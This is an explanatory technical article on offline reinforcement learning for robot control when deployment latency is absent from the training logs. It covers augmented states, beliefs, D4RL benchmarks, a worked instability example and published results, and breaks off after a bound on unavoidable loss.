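# Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Latency Absent From the Training Data

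## What does it mean to train offline and act late?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a control policy from a fixed set of recorded data, without trying out actions during training. This makes it attractive where trial and error is too expensive or dangerous, as in robotics, driving and medicine. The recordings usually pair each action with the state of the system at that moment. Real machines add latency because a camera takes time to deliver an image, a processor takes time to turn the image into a command, and the motors take time to respond. Once deployed, a policy trained on such recordings therefore acts on a state that has already passed, and its performance can collapse.

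In *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025) posed the problem of using static, delay-free data to learn a policy that works under delay. They knew of no earlier method for this problem and proposed one, DT-CORL. Most other work on latency assumes that the learner can interact with the delayed system during training.

### States, returns and Q-values

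Reinforcement learning usually models control as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step $t$, the system is in a state $s_t$, which for a walking robot lists joint angles and velocities. The controller issues an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques. The system then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and yields a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well things are going. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so earlier history adds no information about what comes next.

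A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

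The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Given the exact Q-values of the best policy, acting well would be trivial: in each state, take the action with the highest value. In practice a neural network, the critic, estimates them. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, fits the critic's estimate for one step to a target that contains its own estimate for the next:

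$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Building an estimate on another estimate in this way goes by the name of bootstrapping.

### Why a critic goes wrong on a fixed log

An online learner keeps gathering new experience with its current policy. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one in which the learner has no access to the system, only a fixed dataset of transitions $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$. The behaviour policy, the program or person that chose the logged actions, is typically unknown.

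The problem is the maximum in the target, which ranges over all actions, including ones that the behaviour policy never took in $s'$. These actions are out-of-distribution, so the critic can only extrapolate their values. Suppose a log of a car entering a bend contains only braking and coasting, with true Q-values of 10 and 8. Accelerating there has a true value of −20, but the network has been trained on many straights, where accelerating has a high value, so it estimates 15. The maximum selects this estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the preceding step then includes 14.85 instead of 9.9, and the error carries over to the step before that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the offline version of a familiar online problem, with the added difficulty that the chosen action may be absent from the data.

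Online, the policy would accelerate into the bend and crash, and the crash would be added to its training data. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) stresses that this self-correction is missing offline and describes how the overestimate can compound. Neural networks are smooth functions, so raising the values of neighbouring actions can also raise the overestimate, which then enters the next round of targets. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting error extrapolation error and warns that an estimate can be arbitrarily bad where the dataset holds nothing similar. The usual stabilisers of online training, such as a second critic or a slowly changing copy of the network, reduce the overestimation only slightly, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025). Fu and colleagues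 point to experiments in which Q-values diverged even on trajectories from an expert policy, and they list narrow data among the hard cases.

Four remedies come up again and again in work on delay:

- Behaviour cloning drops rewards and critics altogether and trains a network to copy the logged action in each logged state.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty that pushes down the critic's values for actions outside the log.
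- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) fits its values from logged actions only, so the dangerous maximum never arises. It then clones the log with exponentially more weight on actions that did better than expected.
- TD3+BC takes TD3, a standard online algorithm, and adds a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one.

*Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation* (2025) calls CQL and IQL the most widely used offline algorithms. All four algorithms keep the policy close to the log, which limits performance when the log contains little good behaviour.

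In behaviour cloning, one mistake can lead to many more, which matters for latency. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains this for a task of $H$ steps. At every step, the cloned policy has some chance of entering a state outside the data, where nothing guarantees its accuracy, so it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run. Because this can happen at any of the $H$ steps, and each time can lead to up to $H$ steps of mistakes, the error grows with $H^2$. If the learner could obtain correct actions for the states it actually visits, the error would grow only with $H$. Under latency, the policy also acts on old information, which can take it outside the data.

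### What counts as a delay

Latency enters a control loop in three places. Sensing latency is the time between a state occurring and its measurement reaching the controller. Computation latency is the time the policy needs to turn that measurement into a command. Actuation latency is the time between the command leaving the controller and the motor carrying it out.

Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes an observation delay as $o_t = s_{t-\tau_o}$, where $o_t$ is what the controller receives, and an action delay as a transition that depends on $a_{t-\tau_a}$ instead of $a_t$. Computing time has no equation of its own, so a modeller has to include it in one of these two delays. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, measure the action delay from when computation of the action begins,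 so it includes computing time. They also round every latency up to a whole number of control steps, so a lag of 1.2 steps becomes a delay of 2. The delay $\Delta$ is then the number of control steps between when a state occurs and when an action based on it takes effect.

A constant delay has the same $\Delta$ at every step, while a random delay varies, as it does on a shared wireless network. Ramstedt and colleagues measured the lag between a computer and a flying robot over WiFi and found that it varied. In their model, the controller uses the newest observation it has received and reuses it until a newer one arrives. The observation's age can therefore grow by at most one step at a time, but it can drop by several steps when a newer observation arrives.

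Delayed rewards are a different problem. An advertising system that finds out a week later whether a click led to a purchase still had full information when it chose the advertisement. Working out which past choice led to the purchase is a problem for training. A policy that has stopped learning doesn't use rewards, so late ones cannot hurt it at deployment, while stale observations hurt it at every step. Zhan and colleagues leave reward delay aside as a topic that others have analysed at length. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, let the reward arrive with the delayed state, because a prompt reward would leak information about a state the controller has not yet received.

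### Why constant delays add up

Suppose measurements arrive $\omega$ steps late and commands take effect $\alpha$ steps late, with both delays constant. At time $t$, the controller has the state $s_{t-\omega}$, but the command it issues will act on the state $s_{t+\alpha}$. The last $\omega + \alpha$ commands it issued, which it has on record, drive the $\omega + \alpha$ transitions between those states. The controller therefore decides from one old state and $\omega + \alpha$ past commands, regardless of how the delay is split between sensing and actuation. For example, two steps of sensing lag plus three of actuation lag pose the same problem as five steps of sensing lag.

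With an action delay, the reward for a command comes $\alpha$ steps after the command, so it carries an extra factor $\gamma^\alpha$. That factor is the same for every command, so it does not change which policy is best. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) bases its results on the intuition that a cost can be collected at a different stage from the one that induced it, provided it is discounted properly. The paper reduces a delayed MDP to an MDP without delay that differs only in the size of its state space. Zhan and colleagues rely on the equivalence between action delay and observation delay when they write their whole method in terms of observation delay.

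The simple sum no longer holds when delays are random. Commands may overtake one another or arrive too late to be useful, so the list of issued commands no longer shows which ones moved the system. A time stamp can reveal an observation's age, but the delay of a command still in transit is unknown. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht give a separate result for random delays. Ramstedt and colleagues include both delay values in the state, along with a buffer of the last $K$ commands, where $K$ is the largest possible total delay. If the delays are constant, the two values carry no information and can be dropped. Zhan and colleagues take a common shortcut and treat any latency that stays below a bound of $\Delta$ steps as a fixed delay of $\Delta$.

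Sensors with different lags cause trouble even when each lag is constant. If joint angles arrive after one step and camera images after five, the controller has parts of old states from different times, and no single $\Delta$ describes the delay. Delay can also be part of the system's dynamics. Alves Neto gives the example of interacting machines, where the next state of one depends on a past state of its neighbour. Shifting lag between the sensor and the motor does not remove this kind of delay.

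### The augmented state and the belief

The old state together with the actions since then is the augmented state:

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\ a_{t-\Delta\,:\,t-1})$$

Here $a_{t-\Delta\,:\,t-1}$ is short for the $\Delta$ actions issued from step $t-\Delta$ up to step $t-1$, oldest first.

A cart moves along a line of numbered positions, with actions −1, 0 and +1, and a delay of three steps. At step 10 the stale observation is $s_7 = 4$, and the controller has since issued +1, +1 and −1. The augmented state is $(4, +1, +1, -1)$. If the cart always moves as commanded, it is now at 5. If the three commands had been −1, −1 and −1, the observation would still be 4, but the cart would be at 1.

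A policy that receives only the stale observation cannot distinguish these situations, and the Markov assumption fails. With the augmented state, the assumption holds again. The next augmented state is formed by replacing $s_7$ with $s_8$, dropping the oldest action and appending the new one, which requires no information from before step 7. Lee and colleagues note that the reformulation preserves optimality, so standard algorithms apply to it without modification.

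Now let the cart ignore each nonzero command with probability 0.1. The augmented state no longer fixes the position, but it does fix the probabilities: 74.7% for position 5, 16.3% for position 4, 8.1% for position 6 and 0.9% for position 3. That distribution is the belief. In general,

$$b(s_t \mid x_t) = \int \prod_{i=t-\Delta}^{t-1} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)\; ds_{t-\Delta+1} \cdots ds_{t-1}$$

The formula starts from the stale observation, applies the dynamics once for each action since, and sums over all paths through the unseen states in between. With deterministic dynamics there is only one path, so the belief puts all its weight on one state. The formula contains the dynamics $P$ but no policy, which matters offline because every logged transition is a sample of $P$, whichever controller produced it. The reward in the reformulated problem is the expected reward under the belief.

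The drawback of augmenting the state is the number of augmented states, which is $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|^{\Delta}$ when the sets of states and actions are finite. For each observed position, the cart has 27 action histories at a delay of three steps and about 43 million at a delay of sixteen. Many of these histories are redundant. For example, +1, +1, −1 leads to the same place as −1, +1, +1. Lee and colleagues merge augmented states that have the same belief. They prove that, under deterministic dynamics, at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ states remain and merging preserves the best policy. Under noisy dynamics, beliefs rarely coincide exactly, and they guarantee only a bound on the loss.

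### Why the logs contain no delay

A typical simulator computes a state, waits for an action, and only then advances its clock, so the simulated robot's state doesn't change while the policy decides, even if that takes a minute. The log therefore contains no latency unless somebody adds it on purpose. Zhan and colleagues name simulators, legacy controllers and idealised hardware logs as sources of large datasets that omit deployment latency.

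Processing can put a recording from a real machine into the same form. If an engineer lines up sensor readings and motor commands by time stamp, so that each row holds the state and the command of one instant, the machine's lag disappears from the table. Such a row can still describe the physics correctly, as long as the stamp marks the moment when the command took effect. But it makes the command look like a response to the current reading, when the controller chose it from an earlier one.

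### D4RL, and what a step is worth in milliseconds

Fu and colleagues built D4RL as a common benchmark for offline learning. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically about a million steps, with a simulator that tests the finished policy. They preferred simulators to real systems because a new policy takes actions that aren't in the dataset, and nobody can reliably score those actions from the dataset alone. The simulator also lets researchers studying latency add delay at test time without changing the training data.

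The locomotion tasks are Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and HalfCheetah (a flat running robot with six driven joints). Their datasets differ in which policy produced the data. "Random" comes from an untrained policy, and "medium" from a policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains all the data gathered while training such a policy to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a pure "expert" set as the fifth type.

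In AntMaze, a four-legged robot moves through a maze and receives a reward of 1 only at the goal. In some of the logged trajectories the robot heads for other places, so a policy has to stitch together parts of different trajectories. Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that hammers a nail, opens a door or twirls a pen. One of its datasets has only 25 human demonstrations per task. Zhan and colleagues ran their delay experiments on tasks from all three groups.

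Scores on D4RL are normalised returns:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, but a policy can score below 0 if it does worse than random or above 100 if it beats the expert. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reference returns of −280.18 and 12,135, so one point equals about 124 units of raw return. All datasets for the same robot share these references, so a score of 50 means the same running performance on "medium" as on "expert". In AntMaze, the paper counts how many of 100 attempts reach the goal, so the score is effectively a success rate.

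Delay experiments report $\Delta$ in steps, but the length of a step depends on the task. In the documentation for the current version of these simulators, Gymnasium's *Hopper* and *Walker2D* pages list 0.008 seconds per action (4 frames of 0.002 seconds), while its *Half Cheetah* page lists 0.05 seconds (5 frames of 0.01 seconds). The older documentation of Gym, the software family from which D4RL took its locomotion tasks, gives the same step length for Hopper, and Gym's *Half Cheetah* page also gives 0.05 seconds. The delays that Zhan and colleagues use most, 4, 8 and 16 steps, convert as follows.

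| Task | Numbers in a state | Numbers in an action | One step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 8 ms | 32 ms | 64 ms | 128 ms |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 8 ms | 32 ms | 64 ms | 128 ms |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 50 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms | 800 ms |

At 16 steps of delay, the augmented state has 59 numbers in Hopper and 113 in each of the other two tasks. Zhan and colleagues draw each delay in their random condition uniformly between 1 and the stated maximum. A random delay "of 16" therefore averages 8.5 steps, or 68 ms in Hopper and 425 ms in HalfCheetah, and is a milder test than a constant delay of 16 steps.

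The same delay in steps can mean different latencies on different robots. A 40 ms lag would be five steps in Hopper but, after rounding up, one step in HalfCheetah. The penalty for a late correction also differs. Hopper's episode ends as soon as its torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians or sinks below a height of 0.7, so a fall forfeits all later reward. Walker2d can tilt up to 1 radian either way, but its torso must stay between heights of 0.8 and 2.0. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so it runs its full 1,000 steps however badly it moves, and poor timing slows it down.

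## What happens to an offline policy when latency is added?

A policy can give the right action for every state in its log and still lose control once its input is two steps old. A system with a single number for its state is enough to show this. Let the position $s$ change by whatever the controller commands,

$$s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)$$

and let the policy push back towards zero in proportion to the distance, $a = -0.8\,s$. Without delay, each step leaves a fifth of the previous distance, so a run from 1 continues 0.2, 0.04, 0.008. Suppose this policy produced the log, in runs that started between −1 and 1. Then no logged state lies beyond 1, and no logged action is larger than 0.8.

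With a delay of two steps, the same rule becomes $a(t) = -0.8\,s(t-2)$. If something holds the position at 1 and lets go at step 0, the run goes like this:

| Step | Position | Position the policy receives | Its action | Its action without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.48 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 | −0.16 | +1.12 |
| 4 | −1.56 | −0.6 | +0.48 | +1.25 |
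| 5 | −1.08 | −1.4 | +1.12 | +0.86 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −1.56 | +1.25 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 1.29 | −1.08 | +0.86 | −1.03 |
| 8 | 2.15 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −1.72 |

By step 2 the position has crossed zero, but the policy still receives the old value of 1 and pushes another 0.8 in the wrong direction, which takes the system out of the range of the log. The reading of −1.4 arrives at step 5 and triggers a large push the other way, which continues after the position is back at zero. The swings peak at −1.56, 2.15, −3.20 and 4.55, each about 40% larger than the one before.

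### How much delay a controller tolerates

Control engineers call the factor 0.8 the gain. For a general gain $k$ and delay $\Delta$, trying a solution of the form $s(t) = z^t$ gives

$$z^{\Delta+1} - z^{\Delta} + k = 0$$

The swings die out if every root $z$ of this equation has a size below 1. As $k$ rises from zero, the system becomes unstable when a pair of roots reaches size exactly 1. Such a root has the form $z = e^{i\theta}$, and putting it into the equation gives $\theta = \pi/(2\Delta+1)$ and $k = 2\sin(\theta/2)$. The system is therefore stable for

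$$0 < k < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2\Delta+1)}\right)$$

| Delay in steps | Limit on the gain | What a gain of 0.8 does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | shrinks the distance by 80% per step |
| 1 | 1.00 | swings that shrink by about 11% per step |
| 2 | 0.62 | swings that grow by about 8% per step |
| 4 | 0.35 | swings that grow by about 14% per step |

Alves Neto points out that control theorists have long known that small delays can destabilise otherwise stable systems. Here the policy still works with a delay of one step, though sluggishly, but diverges with a delay of two.

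A policy that performs better without delay can be less stable when delay is added. If the reward penalises only distance from zero, the best gain without delay is 1, which reaches zero in one step. With one step of delay, that gain is at the stability limit, and the swings never die out. A gain of 0.3 would be slow without delay but stable with a delay of four steps, although a delay-free log would contain no evidence for preferring it.

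### Old input, new states and new action histories

Latency changed three things in the example. The policy's input was old, the system visited states beyond 1, and the sequence of actions was unlike any in the log. A logged run from state 1 has the actions −0.8, −0.16, −0.03, whereas the delayed run began with −0.8 three times in a row.

The problem starts with the old input, which makes the policy push when it should have stopped. The wrong push produces a new state, which becomes the policy's input two steps later. In the example, the old input causes all the error, because the linear rule $-0.8\,s$ is as sensible at −1.56 as at 0.5. A neural network fitted to states between −1 and 1 may not be as reliable at −1.56, where its output could be too weak or even have the wrong sign. This would produce more unfamiliar states and action sequences. A policy that receives only the stale observation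 doesn't use the action sequence, but any method that infers the present state from past actions would have to do so from an unfamiliar history.

Experiments with robot policies can partly separate these effects. The policies in the next three works learned by imitation rather than offline reinforcement learning, but the mechanism doesn't depend on rewards.

*Homeward* (2026), which studies robots whose camera view differs from the one in training, adds a delay of 0.25 seconds, or five control steps, in two ways. In the first, the robot holds still while the policy computes. In a test where the camera kept drifting during these pauses, success changed by between −3.3 and +0.3 percentage points. In the second, the robot keeps moving and the policy receives images and joint positions from five steps earlier. This lowered the success of unmodified policies by 15 to 48 points. The policies output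 action chunks, which are short sequences of future actions, and a chunk planned from a position the robot has left repeats motion it has already made. These results suggest that waiting is much less harmful than acting on outdated observations, although the policies in the waiting test had the paper's camera correction and those in the second test did not.

Unfamiliar states can also lower a policy's success without any latency. *VLALagBench* (2026) tests three robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. All three succeed about 97% of the time on the standard object layouts. The benchmark then starts the target object at other points along the path it would follow if it were moving, and keeps it almost still. On a task called *set-down*, success was 93.5% for one policy, 74.0% for another and 56.0% for the third. A moving target reaches such positions while a slow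 policy is computing, so some of the apparent damage from latency is ordinary failure on unfamiliar layouts, and how much depends heavily on the policy.

*DelayOPSD* (2026) shows the feedback between the two on Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks. It measures how much a delay changes the policy's actions, both at moments from the expert data used to train the policy and at moments from the policy's own delayed runs. The table gives the average change over 12 tasks, in hundredths.

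| Moments compared | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.91 | 3.13 |
| Delayed runs that succeeded | 2.84 | 3.75 | 4.62 | 5.87 |
| Delayed runs that failed | 3.38 | 4.62 | 6.92 | 9.47 |

Increasing the delay from one step to four raises the change in the policy's actions by about 60% on the expert data and nearly triples it in the failed runs. The same delay therefore distorts the actions more in the situations that the delay helped to create, and the gap widens as the delay grows. This measurement doesn't separate cause from effect in the failed runs, since a run failing for another reason may also pass through states where the policy is sensitive. But the successful runs show the same pattern more weakly.

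Earlier work on online learning took a similar view. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) trains a delayed policy to copy an undelayed expert. Because delay changes which states the learner visits, the paper uses an imitation algorithm that measures error on those states, which an offline learner cannot collect.

### Why staying close to the log does not help

In the example, an offline algorithm's bias against unlogged actions does not help under delay. At step 2 the policy receives a position of 1 and outputs −0.8, the logged action for that position, as a perfect behaviour clone would. But the action takes effect at −0.6, where the logged action is +0.48. The pair (−0.6, −0.8) appears nowhere in the log, but CQL, IQL and TD3+BC cannot rule it out, because in training they always match an action with the state at the same instant.

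An offline method's caution can even hinder a fix for latency. Lowering the gain from 0.8 to 0.3 would fix the example, but TD3+BC would penalise that change at every logged state because it departs from the data. Another fix is to calculate the current position from the old one and the actions taken since, which changes only the policy's input.

More training on the same kind of data has the same limitation. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that further training changes a robot model's weights, but the policy still computes each command from observations at least $k$ steps old, because the architecture and hardware fix $k$. The paper allows an exception when the state drifts at a constant, known rate, since a policy can then learn to extrapolate and remove the error entirely. Training on a delay-free log gives the policy no incentive to learn this, because every logged state is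 already the present one.

The same paper illustrates how the error grows with the delay. If a machine holds an acceleration command that is wrong by $\Delta a$ (unrelated to the delay $\Delta$) for a time $\tau$, it ends up $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,\tau^2$ away from where it should be. For an error of 1 m/s², that is 5 mm after 100 ms and 20 mm after 200 ms. In a loop that doesn't correct the machine's course, these errors also compound from one step to the next.

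### Unmodified CQL and IQL on Hopper

The most direct evidence on offline reinforcement learning comes from Zhan and colleagues, who trained CQL and IQL on the delay-free Hopper logs and tested the policies under delay without adapting them. Each table cell gives the normalised returns at delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps. For random delays, these are the maximum lengths.

| Log | IQL, constant delay | CQL, constant delay | IQL, random delay | CQL, random delay |
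|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 5.3 / 5.8 / 4.8 | 8.2 / 4.3 / 4.3 | 8.3 / 6.0 / 12.9 | 8.9 / 4.3 / 11.1 |
| Medium-expert | 5.5 / 6.4 / 5.3 | 7.3 / 3.4 / 5.9 | 9.4 / 6.4 / 10.4 | 7.4 / 6.0 / 11.5 |
| Medium-replay | 5.8 / 6.4 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 4.4 / 6.1 | 8.6 / 4.0 / 2.9 | 6.1 / 5.3 / 9.1 |
| Expert | 4.5 / 9.0 / 5.6 | 7.9 / 3.9 / 4.1 | 11.4 / 3.1 / 11.6 | 6.9 / 3.4 / 4.2 |

All 48 scores are below 13. The comparison has no row for zero delay, but the drop can be judged against the quality of the logs. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists an average raw return of 1,422 for the medium Hopper log and 3,511 for the expert log. The controllers that produced these logs therefore had normalised returns of roughly 40 and 100. Under constant delay, policies trained on the medium log scored between 4 and 8, and those trained on the expert log scored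 between 4 and 9.

Averages over a log do not prove that CQL and IQL had learned to hop before the delay was added, but the same experiments offer better evidence for CQL. When Zhan and colleagues gave CQL a network's estimate of the present state, it scored 92.9 on medium-expert, 110.1 on medium-replay and 81.1 on expert at a constant delay of 4 steps. Those logs therefore contain enough information for CQL to learn to hop well, and its single-digit scores are hard to attribute to anything but the stale input. With the same kind of estimate, IQL reached only 18.7 to 27.7 at 4 steps, so some of its weakness may have another cause.

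A score of 5 means that the robot falls over almost immediately. The expert collects about that much reward in 50 steps, which is 0.4 seconds of an episode that can last 8 seconds.

The quality and breadth of the log make hardly any difference. At 4 steps of constant delay, CQL scored 8.6 when trained on medium-replay, which covers the widest range of states, including many clumsy ones, and 7.9 when trained on the narrow expert log. If unfamiliar states were the main problem, the broader data should have helped noticeably more. The result fits the idea that the old input is enough to make the robot fall, though with all scores this low, a modest benefit from broader data would not show.

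The length of the delay makes little difference either. Scores are about as bad at 4 steps as at 16, so the collapse is already complete at 4 steps (32 ms), the shortest constant delay in the table. Random delays of up to 4 steps average 2.5 steps, and scores under them are already between 6.1 and 11.4. These figures do not show where the collapse begins, and they cover only Hopper, the least forgiving of the three locomotion robots.

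### Where the loss begins

For offline policies at shorter delays, the closest evidence comes from tests with lost observations. Hu and colleagues tested a Decision Transformer, an offline method that predicts the next action from the last 20 steps of states, actions and desired return. At each step, the test dropped the new observation with some probability, and the policy then received the last one again. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, performance fell close to zero once the drop rate passed 67%. At that rate the observation is two steps old on average, but this is harsher than a constant two-step delay because one time in five the observation is four or more steps old.

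The Decision Transformer also receives its own past actions, so it had information it could have used to infer the current state. However, it had never encountered a repeated observation in training, and it didn't use that information. Hu and colleagues ran the same test on TD3, which was trained online without dropped observations. Its performance collapsed at about the same rate despite unlimited practice in the simulator, so the collapse isn't specific to offline training.

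The other measurements at one to three steps come from agents trained online, most of them with the delay present during training. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, trained agents at delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, with 20 training runs per condition. They included SAC, a standard online method, and gave its policy only the stale observation. They fit a falling curve to the returns and report the area under it, scaled so that 1 would mean the best return seen at every delay up to 16.

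The results don't include scores for individual delays, but because the fitted curve only falls, a small area under it limits how high it can be at short delays. SAC's area on Hopper is 0.034, and multiplying by 16 gives 0.54, equivalent to about half a step at full performance. The curve therefore cannot be above 54% of the best return at a delay of one step, or above 27% at two steps. The last two columns apply this calculation to other tasks.

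| Task | SAC's return without delay | Area (0 to 1) | At most, 1 step | At most, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,581.5 | 0.013 | 21% | 10% |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000.0 | 0.023 | 37% | 18% |
| Hopper | 3,247.0 | 0.034 | 54% | 27% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,282.5 | 0.034 | 54% | 27% |
| Swimmer | 46.3 | 0.198 | no limit | no limit |
| Reacher | −5.6 | 0.509 | no limit | no limit |

These are limits on a fitted curve, not measured scores, but they indicate that much of the loss occurs within the first two steps for robots that have to balance. Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target, loses performance far more slowly. HalfCheetah loses as much as Hopper, even though it cannot end an episode by falling.

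These agents failed even though they had trained under delay and so had encountered the states and action histories it produces. Part of the reason could be that SAC's critic also trained on mismatched data, with each action paired with an old state. López and Cruz tested this by giving the critic the correctly aligned state during training while the policy kept its stale input. The area on HalfCheetah rose from 0.034 to 0.237. On Hopper it stayed at 0.030, which again suggests that the problem is the policy's stale input.

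Their results may also show the trade-off from the example, where the fastest controller was the most fragile. PPO, another online algorithm, scored only 1,964 on Hopper without delay, compared with SAC's 3,247, but its area was 0.095, nearly three times SAC's. López and Cruz link PPO's robustness to how it limits each policy update. They did not test whether its milder behaviour was the cause.

Even agents that know which actions are pending lose performance at short delays. *At Human Speed* (2018) trained agents on six Atari games at delays of 0 to 5 steps, up to a third of a second, and gave them the queue of pending actions along with the screen. Scores fell significantly with delay on five games, and results on Ms. Pacman were mixed. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained two algorithms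 on four simulated control tasks, including a walking humanoid, at delays of up to 20 steps. Returns fell as the delay grew, about equally for delayed observations and delayed actions. Delayed rewards, which affect only training, generally did comparable harm only at delays of around 100 steps.

The delay at which performance starts to drop varies between systems. For any $d$, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) constructs a decision problem in which a delay of $d$ steps causes no loss of reward, but a delay of $d+1$ causes a fixed loss. The state does not change for the first $d$ steps, and the whole reward depends on a single later action. The first observation arrives just in time for that action if the delay is $d$, but with a delay of $d+1$ the policy has to guess, and it misses the best action half the time.

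On a physical robot, performance can drop even when the delay is shorter than one control step. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran a policy, trained without random latency, at 10 commands per second. The robot moved smoothly with a total lag of about 40 ms, including 30 ms from the cameras and 5 ms from the policy's computation. When the researchers slowed the computation to 60 ms, the motion became jittery and performance dropped substantially. The total lag was then about 95 ms, still less than the 100 ms between commands, so both settings count as a one-step delay when rounded up to whole steps.

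## How much of the loss could any delayed policy avoid?

The CQL and IQL policies fell over on Hopper because they treated an old state as the present one. A policy that also used the actions issued since then could do better, but no policy can use information that has not arrived. The loss therefore has two parts:

$$V^*_0 - V^{\pi} = (V^*_0 - V^*_\Delta) + (V^*_\Delta - V^{\pi})$$

$V^*_0$ is the best expected return without delay, $V^*_\Delta$ is the best that any policy can achieve from the augmented state, and $V^\pi$ is the return of the policy being evaluated. No delayed policy can avoid the loss $V^*_0 - V^*_\Delta$, but a better policy could in principle recover the remaining loss, $V^*_\Delta - V^\pi$.

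### Deterministic systems

When the dynamics are deterministic, the augmented state determines the present state, so a controller with a perfect predictor can act as the best undelayed policy would. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* confirms that the unavoidable loss is zero in this case.

The start of a run is an exception because no observation arrives for the first $\Delta$ steps, so the controller has to rely on whatever it knows about the starting state. With a constant reward per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 16 steps account for 15% of the discounted return, though only 1.6% of the plain sum over 1,000 steps. Actions taken during these steps can also do lasting damage. In the experiments of *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, each run began with a few random actions to fill the action history, and these could leave HalfCheetah head-down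 before the policy took over. In Swimmer, the random actions may have provided helpful initial speed, since the delayed policy scored slightly higher than its undelayed expert.

Even when some delayed policy could avoid a loss, that policy can be hard to learn. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained five methods online in deterministic simulators with a delay of 25 steps, which is 0.2 seconds in Hopper and 1.25 seconds in HalfCheetah. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a SAC agent trained without delay gets 1.

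| Task | SAC given the augmented state | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Walker2d | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid | 0.05 | 0.25 |

SAC's input was enough to calculate the present state, yet SAC still lost nearly all its performance. The best methods in the table train the critic on actual states, which the learner receives once the delay has passed, and give the augmented state only to the policy. The delay hid the same information from every method, so the differences between the columns come from learning. The score above 1 on Hopper shows that the undelayed reference agent was not optimal.

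### A coin that nobody can predict

Randomness changes how much of the loss a delayed policy can avoid. In an artificial environment, built only for illustration, a fair coin sets the state to L or R at each step. Two of the actions, L and R, give a reward of 1 if they match the state and 0 otherwise. A third, safe action always gives 0.7. The discount factor is 0.9.

Without delay, the policy sees the coin and earns 1 at every step, for a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With a delay of one step, it sees only the previous toss, which doesn't help predict the current one. Guessing earns 0.5 per step, or 5 in total, while the safe action earns 7 in total. So 3 of the 10 points are unavoidably lost, and a policy that guesses loses another 2 that it could have kept by taking the safe action. A longer delay doesn't change these values, because no earlier toss helps predict the current one.

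A better predictor would not help here, since the correct prediction is 50% for each side. The policy has to choose an action that the best undelayed policy never takes. So even a perfect belief about the present state is not enough if the controller then acts as it would have without delay.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* gives a general bound on the unavoidable loss in finite systems. One of its terms is the immediate cost of not knowing the state:

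$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[\max_a r(s,a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

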